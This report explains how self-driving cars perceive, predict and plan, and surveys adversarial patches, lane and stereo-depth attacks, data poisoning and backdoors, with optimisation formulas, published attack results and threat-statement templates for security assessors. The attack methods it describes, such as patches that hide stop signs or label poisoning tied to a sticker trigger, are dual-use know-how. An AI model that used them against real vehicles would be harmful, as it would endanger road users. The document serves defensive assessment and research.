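# Adversarial and data-poisoning threats to autonomous driving perception and prediction

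## How a self-driving car perceives, predicts and plans

A self-driving car's software turns sensor readings into a description of the road, forecasts how other road users will move, and chooses a path and a speed. Machine-learning models do much of this. They learn from large collections of examples, whereas older software followed rules that engineers wrote by hand. Attackers can interfere with these models by changing what the sensors record while the car drives, or by tampering with the examples before training. The harm depends on how later stages of the software handle the resulting errors, because a model's mistake can injure someone only if it affects braking or steering.

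Suppose a self-driving car, the ego vehicle, is approaching a junction with a stop sign at about 30 km/h, and a second car is keeping pace in the lane to its left. The ego vehicle has to stop at the line and keep clear of the second car. In the classical design, a chain of separate modules handles this task, and each module produces its own output. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) traces this design back more than two decades.

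### From sensors to a list of objects

Cameras record colour and texture. LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times the echoes to produce a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions. Radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures speed. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, assigns geometry to LiDAR, reading signs and traffic lights to cameras, and tracking speed to radar, which also works through heavy rain, fog and dust.

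In the junction scene, all three kinds of sensor detect the car alongside, but only the cameras can read the stop sign. LiDAR detects the sign only as a flat plate on a pole. An attacker therefore has to fool only the cameras to get the sign misread, but may have to fool all three kinds of sensor to hide the car.

The ego vehicle also works out its position by combining satellite positioning and motion sensors with a stored map. Waymo treats its detailed map as another input alongside the sensors. If the map lists a stop sign, the car has a second source for it, but it has no such backup for a temporary sign that a road crew put up that morning.

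Before any model runs, software filters the raw sensor data, aligns it in time and space, and often merges it. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) treats this step as separate from perception. Perception then identifies objects, lanes and signs in the processed data. Its central part is the detector, a neural network that outputs a class, a confidence score, and a box marking position and size for each object it finds. Software discards boxes that score below a threshold. The remaining detections in this scene might be "stop sign, 35 metres ahead, 0.94" and "car, one lane to the left, 0.98".

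*Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, a 2024 survey by Chi, Msahli and colleagues, describes two main families of detectors for camera images. Single-stage networks locate and classify objects in one pass, which makes them fast. Region-proposal networks first pick out promising areas and then classify them, which requires more computation. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a broader design, in which one encoder fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data over time and outputs objects together with learned numerical summaries of the scene. Test results on an older single-camera detector may carry over poorly to such a system.

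### Tracking

A basic detector handles one frame at a time. The tracker links detections across frames, so the system can recognize the car alongside as the same car from one moment to the next and estimate its speed and heading. The tracker predicts each tracked object's position in the new frame, looks for a detection nearby, and corrects the object's estimated position and speed if it finds one.

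A detection that matches no tracked object may be a real object coming into view or just noise. Suppose that at ten frames a second, a false detection appears at a given spot in one frame out of every hundred. A car that reacted to each of them would brake needlessly about every ten seconds. If the tracker waits for three detections in a row, chance alone produces a false object there about once in 28 hours. Waiting also lets the tracker estimate the object's speed, which the predictor needs and a single position can't provide.

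A tracker also waits for several missed detections before it drops an object, because a passing van can briefly hide the neighbouring car, or glare can lower the car's detection score below the threshold. If the detector misses a real car in one frame out of ten, a tracker that deleted objects at the first miss would lose the car about once a second. A tracker that deleted them only after five consecutive misses would lose it about once in three hours. During the misses, the tracker updates the car's estimated position using its last estimated speed.

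These figures are illustrative and assume that errors in successive frames are independent. That assumption fails under attack, because a misleading marking is still there in the next frame. A tracker is therefore good at removing chance errors but bad at removing persistent ones, although an attacker still has to sustain the error for as long as the tracker's settings require. Waiting for confirmation also reduces safety, because every frame spent confirming a real obstacle leaves less distance for braking.

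The tracker passes on a list of confirmed objects, each with an identity, a size, a speed and a short history of positions.

### Prediction, and how to score it

Trajectory prediction uses those histories and the map to forecast where each road user will be over the next several seconds. It usually outputs more than one possible path, each with a probability. For the car alongside, the paths might be "slows and stops at the line" (70%), "carries on through" (20%) and "moves into the ego vehicle's lane" (10%).

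Predictors can fail without an attack. On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi operated by Zoox, an Amazon-owned company, collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, attributes the collision to faulty prediction. At more than 40 miles an hour, the software could be wrongly confident about what another vehicle would do, leaving the robotaxi unable to avoid it.

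Researchers score forecasts with two measures, both based on the straight-line distance *d*ₜ, in metres, between the predicted and true positions at each time step *t*. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of these distances over all *n* time steps, (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last time step, *d*ₙ.

In this example, the predictor forecasts that the neighbour will brake in its own lane, but the neighbour brakes late and drifts towards the ego vehicle. The positions below give the distance in metres from the neighbour's current position, first forwards and then sideways.

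| Time ahead | Predicted position | True position | Distance apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8.0, 0.0 | 8.0, 0.5 | 0.5 m |
| 2 seconds | 14.0, 0.0 | 14.9, 1.2 | 1.5 m |
| 3 seconds | 18.0, 0.0 | 20.4, 3.2 | 4.0 m |

The ADE is (0.5 + 1.5 + 4.0) / 3 = 2.0 metres and the FDE is 4.0 metres. Both would be the same if the neighbour had drifted 3.2 metres away from the ego vehicle, which would have been harmless. For predictors that output several paths, benchmarks often score only the one closest to the truth (minADE and minFDE), and this can make a model look good even if it gave the right path a tiny probability.

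### Planning and control

The planner receives the ego vehicle's position, the map, the tracked objects and forecasts of their motion, and uses them to choose a trajectory, a series of positions with a speed at each. In this example, the trajectory is a smooth slowdown to the stop line that stays clear of the neighbour's likely paths. The control software converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The car moves, the sensors record a slightly different view, and the cycle starts again.

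An error can enter at any stage of this chain, and its effect depends on the stage. If the detector misses the stop sign and the map does not list it, the planner has no reason to stop. If the tracker drops the neighbour, the planner treats the left lane as free. If the tracker keeps the neighbour but the forecast wrongly has it cutting in, the ego vehicle may brake hard unnecessarily. Other errors are corrected before they affect the plan. For example, a stop sign that is missed for only one frame will probably change nothing.

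### Modular and end-to-end designs

The chain just described is modular, so engineers can inspect what passes between the parts, debug each part separately and replace one without rebuilding the rest. The weakness of this design is that the parts may not work well together. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that a team may tune its detector to a score that has little to do with good planning, or build a predictor whose forecasts the planner cannot use. Errors also accumulate from stage to stage, as *PRISM* (2026) notes, and no single objective covers the whole system.

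An end-to-end driving model is a single learned model that maps sensor data to a planned path or directly to the controls. Training adjusts the whole model together by measuring how far its driving departs from the desired driving, working backwards through the network to find how each internal number contributed to the error, and changing every number slightly to reduce that error. This correction runs from the steering command back to the camera pixels, whereas in a modular system it stops at the edge of each module.

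Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two phases of training. In the first, the model learns to imitate human driving recorded by a large fleet. In the second, developers train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, on rare and dangerous situations taken from the fleet or generated in simulation. The fleet keeps sending back new data, and developers retrain the model on a selection of it, so an assessor has to examine the fleet's data pipeline as part of the system.

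*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists the lack of interpretability among the main difficulties of end-to-end systems. If the car drives through the junction without stopping, there may be no object list to show whether it detected the stop sign, so the tester can judge only the path.

In practice, the two designs overlap. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded, since many systems under that name keep recognisable perception and prediction parts but train them to improve the final plan. UniAD, a research model that *PRISM* cites as the first unified framework of this kind, works this way. An assessor learns more from finding out which intermediate outputs a system produces, and which of them the planner uses, than from the system's label.

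### What is on the road in late 2026

Most of the current market falls under two levels of SAE J3016, the industry's 0-to-5 automation scale. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes while a human driver supervises and stays responsible. A Level 4 car, such as a driverless robotaxi, needs no human driver within a defined area and set of conditions.

Waymo's system combines features of the two designs. According to the company's 2025 description, training signals pass through the entire model, as in an end-to-end system, but the model still produces explicit objects and a road layout. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows the final stage producing both driving actions and predictions for other road users. A separate onboard layer then checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. Waymo built a purer end-to-end model, EMMA, in 2024. Understanding AI's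 *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes it as a research prototype with poor spatial reasoning and high computing costs. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president said that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. Axios observed that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with Waymo's head start.

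Zoox stays closer to the classical chain. Zoox (2026) lists five functions (localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control) and adds a collision checker that uses its own perception. The Next Web (2026) reports that the checker can veto a trajectory from the main system. The separate perception is important for security because a checker that relied on the main system's object list would miss every object the list omitted. According to Waymo's 2025 post, its main model supplies some of the signals for its trajectory check, so the model and the check may share some errors.

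Tesla is the best-known case at the other end. It uses cameras without LiDAR, and according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, a single neural network has handled everything from camera input to the controls since version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024. Tesla's head of AI described the system the same way in a post that Teslarati reported, and contrasted it with rivals that keep perception, planning and control separate. Version 15 began reaching customers on 21 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* that its new image-interpreting component also serves Tesla's robotaxis. Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the 25x safety claim lacks a baseline.

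The same software family thus appears at two levels of automation. In customers' cars it is driver assistance, and Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page says that it does not replace the driver. IT之家's *特斯拉FSD v15早期版本已上路，Robotaxi车队率先搭载* (2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's earnings call, says that an early build of version 15 was already running without supervision in the robotaxis in July. If an attack causes an error that an alert driver would correct, these robotaxis have no driver to correct it.

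Axios also names Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems. Nebot and Berrio Perez expect supervised end-to-end driving to spread among established carmakers from 2026 through partnerships such as Mercedes-Benz with NVIDIA and Volkswagen with Rivian. Nearly all of these descriptions come from the companies and leave out most of what a security assessor would want to know.

### The basic vocabulary of attacks

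An evasion attack changes a trained model's input to cause an error. At the junction, someone might have put a marking on the stop sign that makes the detector miss it. The driver alongside could also carry out an evasion attack by moving in a way that makes the predictor forecast a lane change that never happens.

In data poisoning, an attacker alters training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, for instance by relabelling pictures of stop signs. This happens before the model is used in a car, and perhaps far from the car itself. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered.

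A backdoor is a learned fault that stays hidden until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears. For example, a model might detect ordinary stop signs and pass its tests, but fail on a sign with a particular sticker. In a predictor, the trigger could be a manoeuvre by the car alongside. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning the training data, but poisoning can also make a model perform worse overall.

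The remaining terms describe what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate which change to the sign would lower the detector's confidence most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can learn only from the model's outputs, or even just from whether the car stops. Chi and colleagues noted in 2024 that most of the strongest attacks assumed white-box access, while the models in most commercial vehicles were black boxes to outsiders.

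An attacker who cannot inspect the ego vehicle's detector can develop the attack on a surrogate, a model that is open to inspection, such as a public stop-sign detector. The ego vehicle's detector sometimes makes the same mistake as the surrogate. Gupta and Passerone also list eight kinds of attack on a car's vision system, including model extraction, in which the attacker steals a model's workings. A good enough copy would give the attacker a surrogate very close to the real target.

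## How attacks on driving differ from attacks on image classifiers

The textbook evasion attack targets an image classifier, a model that gives a whole picture a single label. The attacker takes an image that the model labels correctly and changes its pixels slightly until the model mislabels it. Attacks on self-driving cars exploit the same weakness in learned models but differ in nearly every other way.

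Write *x* for the image, as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, *y* for its correct label and *f* for the classifier. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker looks for the change *δ* that solves

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over *δ*, subject to |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*.

The bound *ε* keeps the change too small for a person to notice. A common choice is 8/255, which lets each pixel change by at most 8 on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. With white-box access, the attacker calculates how the loss responds to each pixel, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change that exceeds *ε*, and repeats.

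On the road, the attacker instead chooses a physical change *a* from the set *A* of changes that this person could really make. At each time step *t*, the sensors record *s*ₜ = *R*(*w*ₜ, *a*, *c*), where *w*ₜ is the state of the road, including the ego vehicle, and *c* stands for conditions such as light, weather and approach speed. The car's software *π* turns the readings so far into a command *u*ₜ = *π*(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ), and the scene moves on to *w*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*w*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *a*). The problem becomes

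maximise *P*(*H*) over *a* in *A*,

where *H* is a harmful event during the encounter, such as crossing a stop line without stopping, and *P* is its probability across the conditions *c*. Outsiders rarely know *π*, and nobody knows *F* exactly, so attackers and testers both work with surrogates and simulators.

### Objects, light and motion instead of pixels

A classifier attack produces pixel values, but doesn't specify a physical object that would make a real camera record them. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of 53 papers, calls this the system-to-AI gap. Half of the attacks reviewed changed the surface appearance of an object, for instance with a printed patch. Others changed an object's shape or position, or aimed light, radio signals or sound at a sensor.

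The attacker loses control over most of the image, since a sticker on a sign can't alter the sky behind it. But the bound *ε* no longer applies, so a patch can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, provided nobody finds it odd enough to report or remove.

A camera records less detail from farther away. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, it records a sign 0.75 metres wide as 150 pixels across at 10 metres, but as only 2,000 × 0.75 / 50 = 30 pixels across at 50 metres, where fine detail in a pattern is lost. Lighting also affects whether an attack works. Gupta and Passerone describe sign patches that headlights activate at night and that are hard to notice by day, so a test programme run only in daylight would miss them.

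A hostile driver can steer and brake to change the position history that the predictor receives, without using an adversarial pattern. These changes are limited to what a car can physically do.

### Many frames, distances and angles

A car travelling at 30 km/h covers the last 50 metres to a stop sign in six seconds. At ten frames a second, its detector processes about 60 images of the sign, each from a slightly different distance and angle. Fooling the detector on one image achieves little, so attackers optimise a patch over many simulated views at once.

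The car's memory can make hiding a sign even harder. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, showed a sign to stationary cars for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still had the sign in memory and cleared it only after passing its position. An attacker hiding a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while one planting a false sign needs to succeed only for a moment.

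Suppose there are *n* such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability *p*, independently of the others. Hiding then works with probability *p*ⁿ, and planting with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With ten moments, a hiding attack with *p* = 90% works on 35% of approaches, while a planting attack with *p* = 10% works on 65%. But successive frames are strongly related, which narrows the difference. If all ten moments always had the same outcome, both probabilities would equal *p*. Wang and colleagues found that some hiding attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less once they accounted for memory, even with white-box access.

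They also tested published attacks on the cars themselves, all 2023 or 2024 models from leading US brands, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. They reproduced three hiding attacks, built each one on two public surrogate detectors, and tested the results against every sign-recognition function the cars offered, which gave 30 combinations with three runs each. Two combinations, both on stop signs and against the same car, worked in every run, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported against models the attacker had not seen.

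Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason for the low rate. Their results complicate that explanation, because the one car without this kind of memory resisted all six stop-sign attacks, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Differences between the surrogates and the cars' own detectors may matter as much. The low speed also helped the cars, since a camera records six times as many frames over the same stretch at 5 mph as at 30 mph. Three failures are also weak evidence about any single attack, since one that worked on 63% of approaches would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time.

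*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) says it is unclear how far such attacks carry over from one system to another. This is partly because earlier teams used particular vehicles and purpose-built courses that other researchers cannot easily reproduce.

### Several sensors, and outputs other than labels

In driving, *s*ₜ combines readings from several sensors. To hide an object from both camera and LiDAR, an attacker must control both its appearance and its shape, whereas altering a stop sign only has to affect the camera readings.

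*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies in which an attack changed what a vehicle did. It classes ten of the target systems as multi-sensor and correctly concludes that sensor fusion does not make a car immune. However, several of those ten attacks targeted a task that one kind of sensor handles alone, such as reading a traffic light, and only one used a physical object to deceive camera and LiDAR together. Nearly all ten also required white-box knowledge of the model.

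The outputs also differ. A classifier can only get its label wrong, whereas a detector can miss an object, report one that isn't there, or put a real one at the wrong distance. A predictor can predict the wrong path for a neighbouring car. An end-to-end driving model may output only a planned path, so the attacker's loss has to measure how bad that path is.

*Off the Rails* (2026) reports an attack of this last kind on research models that generate candidate paths and score them. For one model, DiffusionDrive, a single patch design used across all scenes raised the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. Time to collision is the gap to another object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In one driving log examined more closely, the patch caused more collisions but no off-road or wrong-way driving, so a tester who measured only lane departures would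 have recorded no effect.

### Success as a change in driving

Those figures come from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths against recorded scenes. A bad path therefore doesn't change what the cameras record next, although it would on a road.

Shen and colleagues used the term "AI-to-system gap" for the step from a model's error to the car's behaviour. An error may not change how the car drives, because the missed object may still be too far away to matter or the tracker may keep following it through the missed frames. In 2022 they found that only about a quarter of the work they reviewed had tested the whole driving system, and only 7.4% of the work on camera object detection had. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that all earlier work on object-hiding attacks had counted missed detections frame by frame.

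A car's actions change what it senses next, which can help either the attacker or the car. A small steering error may take the car past a misleading marking, letting it correct its course from the next frames, or may bring the marking closer to the centre of the image and make the next error larger. *AD²* (2026) warns of such compounding errors and notes that closed-loop tests of end-to-end models under attack remain scarce.

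### Writing a usable threat statement

A threat statement must specify the terms of the driving problem to be testable, and "a sticker could fool the car" is too vague to do so. The attacker's access and physical limits define the set *A*, and the attacker's knowledge determines how well they can search it. The attacker's goal defines the event *H*, and the measure of success specifies how the tester will estimate *P*(*H*).

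Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attacker by what they can access. An outsider can only change the car's surroundings or interfere with its sensors. An insider at inference time can alter a model's input while the car is running, for example through malware. An insider at training time can alter the data used to train the model. The reviewers often had to infer the attacker's access from a paper's description of its algorithm because the paper did not state it.

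The study also separates knowledge of the model from knowledge of the system around it. Most of the attackers in its sample had full access to the model but knew little about the rest of the car. An assessor should state what the attacker knows about each, since someone who has downloaded a public detector may not know how the planner uses its output.

The following statements are examples to adapt, and the numbers in them are illustrative.

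| | Someone alters a roadside sign | A hostile driver is nearby | A contractor labels data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | The face of one public stop sign | One ordinary car in the next lane | Labels for 20,000 of 2 million images; no power to edit the images |
| **Knowledge** | Public detectors as surrogates; nothing about the target | The ego vehicle's visible reactions; perhaps a surrogate predictor | The labelling rules; nothing about the model's internals |
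| **Physical limits** | The change survives weather and leaves the sign readable to people | The car's own limits of grip and acceleration; no contact; no traffic offence | A poisoning rate of at most 1%; reviewers check some labels |
| **Goal** | The ego vehicle crosses the line without stopping | The ego vehicle brakes hard for a cut-in that never comes | The trained model misses stop signs that carry one common sticker |
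| **Measure** | Share of approaches without a stop, compared with an unaltered sign | Share of encounters with needless hard braking | Miss rates with and without the sticker, then share of approaches without a stop |

To measure the effect of the altered sign, the tester repeats the same approaches with a clean sign and looks for a difference. Because the stored map can back up the detector, the tester should run the approaches both with and without a map entry for the sign. The experiment by Wang and colleagues closely matches the first three rows of this statement, but they instead recorded whether the dashboard displayed the sign at the right time. An assessor can learn from this what a human driver would have been shown, but not what a driverless car would do.

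The effect of a hostile driver's swerve can't be measured by removing it, as one would remove an altered pattern from a sign, because removing the swerve changes how the ego vehicle should respond. If the neighbouring car really cuts in, hard braking is correct and the attacker has achieved nothing through the predictor. One solution is to replay the encounter in simulation and give the planner the neighbour's true future path instead of the forecast. If the ego vehicle no longer brakes hard, the forecast caused the braking. The closest studies in the 2026 taxonomy tested an attack that used a pattern on the back of a lead vehicle and a backdoor that responded to a lead car's speed and position. Neither attacked an ordinary trajectory predictor through motion alone.

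The contractor's statement has to record what the contractor can access. A contractor who can change labels but not images cannot add a trigger to the data, so the trigger has to be something the images already contain, such as a common sticker. The fault would then appear at any junction where someone had put that sticker on a sign, even if the contractor never went near the road. A contractor who can also upload or edit images has a far wider choice of triggers, and the assessor needs a separate statement for that case. The measure should include the miss rates both with and without the trigger, because a backdoor shows only in the difference between them.

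### Which components and failure chains researchers have studied

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues began with 9,748 papers published between January 2017 and January 2024. They filtered these by venue, title and abstract, followed citations in both directions, read 50 papers closely, and kept 21. They sorted the 21 under 12 headings, which cover the attacker (capability, knowledge and type of attack), the target and its setting, and the results for the model and the vehicle.

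Of the 21 studies, thirteen attacked perception, seven attacked end-to-end driving models, and one attacked a planning model that controls a car's speed in congested traffic. None attacked a learned model for localisation or low-level control, and none targeted trajectory prediction on its own. The earlier review by Shen and colleagues found no attacks on prediction or planning. Nineteen of the 21 attacks were evasion attacks and two were data poisoning. Eighteen concerned cars and three concerned drones, and most ran in simulators.

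For each attack, the taxonomy also traces how one error led to the next. Six of these failure chains show the range.

| What the attacker changed | What the model got wrong | What the vehicle did |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern on the back of a lead vehicle | Missed the vehicle or placed it too far away | Accelerated into it |
| Markings on the road surface | Detected a lane line that did not exist | Drove towards oncoming traffic |
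| A small object at the roadside | Detected it as a car | Stopped or suddenly changed lane |
| Light aimed at a camera | Misread the colour of a traffic light | Ran a red light or froze |
| The camera image, through inside access | Filled with false boxes, slowed down and lost track of a real object | Hit another car |
| Training data for a speed controller | Chose the wrong acceleration when a lead car performed the trigger | Hit the car in front |

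A test that checked only whether each output was correct would miss the fifth chain, because the attack caused harm through delay. In the third chain, the model detected an obstacle that wasn't there and the car stopped for it, which can be dangerous on a fast road but only a nuisance on a quiet one.

In some attacks, researchers aimed for a particular outcome, such as steering the vehicle in a chosen direction. In others, they caused whatever model error they could and observed what the vehicle did. Targeted attacks require more knowledge of the system, but their results are easier to interpret because the researchers must say in advance which behaviour counts as success.

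The 21 studies can't be used to estimate how often attacks succeed, because the reviewers excluded papers that reported no failure of the whole vehicle. This left out attacks that fooled a model but did not make the vehicle fail. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues note a lack of research on why some model errors do not lead to vehicle failures. Their search also ended in January 2024, too early to include attacks on newer path-generating models such as those in *Off the Rails*.

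### What people have done to robotaxis

Interference with deployed robotaxis has so far looked much cruder. In Denver, where Waymo began service in September 2026, a man has repeatedly pulled his Toyota Corolla in front of its cars, boxed them in with traffic cones and thrown eggs at them. Stumpf cites a police report of about 30 incidents (*Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*), and Tangermann (2026) puts Waymo's costs at roughly $2,000 (*Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*). Prosecutors declined to bring charges because they saw no damage, though they were still collecting evidence.

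Tangermann gives two explanations for why the cones work: the cars treat them as marking a closed area, and the cones block the cameras. An assessor should treat these as different faults. Under the first explanation, perception worked correctly and the planner followed a sensible rule, so the attacker disrupted the system without making any component fail, and a more robust detector would not have helped.

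*Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) showed in simulation that ordinary objects beside a clear lane could make the planner in open-source driving software stop the car permanently.

Pedestrians can exploit the same caution. Carscoops' *PSA* describes a September 2026 video in which a man hid behind a pole and jumped into the road in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi without pedals or a steering wheel. The car stopped, and he made it stop several more times. This held up the driver of a Jeep behind it, who had to change lanes. The braking was correct, but it let a stranger control when the car moved and put other traffic at some risk.

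Being stuck can also endanger the people inside. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reported vandalism that left a Waymo passenger helpless and in grave danger. Elsewhere vandals have slashed robotaxis' tyres and set the cars on fire. A threat assessment should therefore include immobilising the car among the attacker's goals, alongside causing crashes and missed signs.

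None of these incidents involved an adversarial pattern or poisoned data. A single web search for confirmed adversarial-pattern attacks on public roads found research papers but no incidents. The search did not cover poisoning, incident databases or regulators' records, so it does not rule out such attacks. An attack could also be mistaken for an ordinary fault. A car that runs a stop sign because of a sticker leaves much the same evidence as one that missed the sign in low sun, unless investigators keep the camera images and examine the sign before someone cleans it.

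## Testing cameras, LiDAR and sensor fusion against attack

A threat statement specifies what an attacker may change, and a perception test measures how often those changes cause errors. The error rate means little unless it is reported with the sensor, the distance, the speed, what the attacker knew, and whether the test used a moving car. Published results often omit at least one of these details.

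### Printed patterns and changing views

To fool the camera of an approaching car, a printed pattern has to work across many views. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, achieved this by optimising for the average over many random views, a method they called expectation over transformation. They 3D-printed a toy turtle that an image classifier labelled as a rifle from most viewpoints. Later work applied the method to detectors, where the attacker solves

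maximise *E*[ *J*(*f*(*x* ⊕ *t*(*a*))) ] − *λV*(*a*) over *a*.

Here *a* is the pattern, *x* is a photograph of a road scene and *f* is the detector. The transformation *t* is one random combination of size, angle, lighting and blur, drawn from a set *T* of conditions the attacker expects. The symbol ⊕ means pasting the transformed pattern onto the right object in the photograph. *J* is a score that rises as the detector's output gets closer to the error the attacker wants, and *E* is the average over photographs and transformations. *V*(*a*) penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce and detail too fine for a camera to record, and *λ* sets the weight of that penalty.

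The attacker's software can't average over every possible view, so it estimates the average from a batch of random views. It averages each pixel's effect on the score across the batch, adjusts the pattern slightly, and repeats with a new batch. This requires white-box access to *f* or a surrogate.

The most informative part of the formula for an assessor is *T*. A pattern optimised for daylight between 5 and 20 metres may do nothing at 40 metres or at night, so a test team that builds its own attacks with too narrow a *T* will underestimate the threat. But a very wide *T* also weakens the attack, because one pattern has to be a compromise across all the views. It is safer to build several patterns, each for a different part of the car's operating conditions, than to rely on one general pattern.

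The average also doesn't show where the attack works. Suppose two patterns each hide a stopped car in 80% of frames as the ego vehicle approaches from 150 metres at 50 km/h. The first stops working inside 30 metres. With half a second's delay and braking at 6 m/s², the ego vehicle needs about 23 metres to stop, so it can still avoid the car. The second fails beyond 120 metres but hides the car from there to the point of impact. If *J* counts successful frames, both patterns get the same score. Testers should therefore report success by distance. They should also repeat the runs with a plain patch of the same size, because covering part of an object can hide it without any optimisation.

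Some attacks are designed to work only from a narrow range of viewpoints. In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) attacked detectors they had no access to, using anamorphic art, in which a distorted picture takes shape only from a particular viewpoint. In the open-source driving simulator CARLA, the patterns succeeded more than 90% of the time in good conditions and 60–80% in degraded ones. They took effect 6 to 10 metres away, which a car at 30 km/h covers in about a second. The attack was not tested on a real car. A tester who samples viewpoints sparsely could miss such an attack.

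### Hiding a real object and making a false one appear

Hiding a car and making one appear use the same optimisation with a different *J*. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for each object and then discards the duplicates. To hide a car, the attacker must lower the confidence of every box on it below the detector's threshold, so *J* rises as the highest confidence among those boxes falls. To make a car appear, the attacker needs only one box above the threshold, so *J* is the confidence of a single box of the chosen class.

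An attacker may not need optimisation to create a false object. If someone puts a life-size photograph of a pedestrian at the roadside, a detector that reports a pedestrian has described the image correctly. The error is treating a flat picture as a person, and the car needs some measurement of depth to avoid it.

Testers need separate baselines for attacks that hide real objects and attacks that create false ones. For hiding attacks, the baseline is the miss rate on the same object without the pattern. If a detector misses a car in 5% of frames normally and in 65% with the pattern, the attack has raised the miss rate by 60 percentage points. For false objects, the baseline is the number of false detections at the same place with the pattern removed. A single "attack success rate" that pools the two is hard to use, because a missed car can lead to a collision while a false one usually leads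 to needless braking. Whether either error changes how the car drives depends on the tracker and planner, so that effect needs a separate test.

### Lane detection

Lane detection produces lines or a path instead of boxes, so the attacker bends the estimated lane rather than hiding an object. The car then follows the bent lane.

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) attacked OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps a car centred in its lane, using a patch on the road that looked like dirt. Because the patch makes the car drift, it also changes what the camera sees next, so they simulated how the car would move after each frame and optimised the patch over the whole resulting sequence. On highways, they counted the attack as a success if the car moved about 0.74 metres sideways, enough to reach the lane line, within 2.5 seconds (their figure for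 a driver's average reaction time).

With white-box knowledge, the attack succeeded in at least 97.5% of 80 scenarios built from recordings of real drives, and took 0.9 seconds on average. In simulation it caused a collision in every run, including runs with automatic emergency braking. The researchers also fed a precomputed attack into a real vehicle's controls to see what the car would do after the lane model failed. They did not drive a car over a full-size patch on a public road.

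In *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, Sato and Chen (2022) later found that the usual accuracy scores for lane models poorly predicted how well a car would drive with them, and that models with better scores could even drive worse. A lane test should therefore report the car's sideways displacement in metres over time. This measure also works for an end-to-end driving model that has no lane output. The 2021 success rate is weak evidence about such a model, because it came from one lane-centring system whose internals the attacker knew.

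### Distance from a pair of cameras

Stereo cameras estimate distance by comparing two images taken side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how many pixels it has shifted between them. If *F* is the focal length in pixels and *B* is the gap between the cameras in metres, a shift of *s* pixels corresponds to a distance of

*Z* = *FB* / *s*.

With *F* = 1,000 and *B* = 0.12, a shift of 10 pixels corresponds to a distance of 12 metres. If the surface has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 5, 10 and 15 pixels all match almost equally well, giving distances of 24, 12 and 8 metres. A very small difference between the two images can determine which one the software picks.

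In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) found that simple repeating patterns, made without adversarial machine learning, give an attacker fine control over the estimated distance of a real obstacle. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and correct for their alignment. The attack worked on two standard matching algorithms, three learned depth models, a model that combines stereo with LiDAR, and two commercial cameras. On one of these cameras, the ZED2, it made an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or up to 12 metres closer. These figures are the largest shifts and don't measure how often the attack works.

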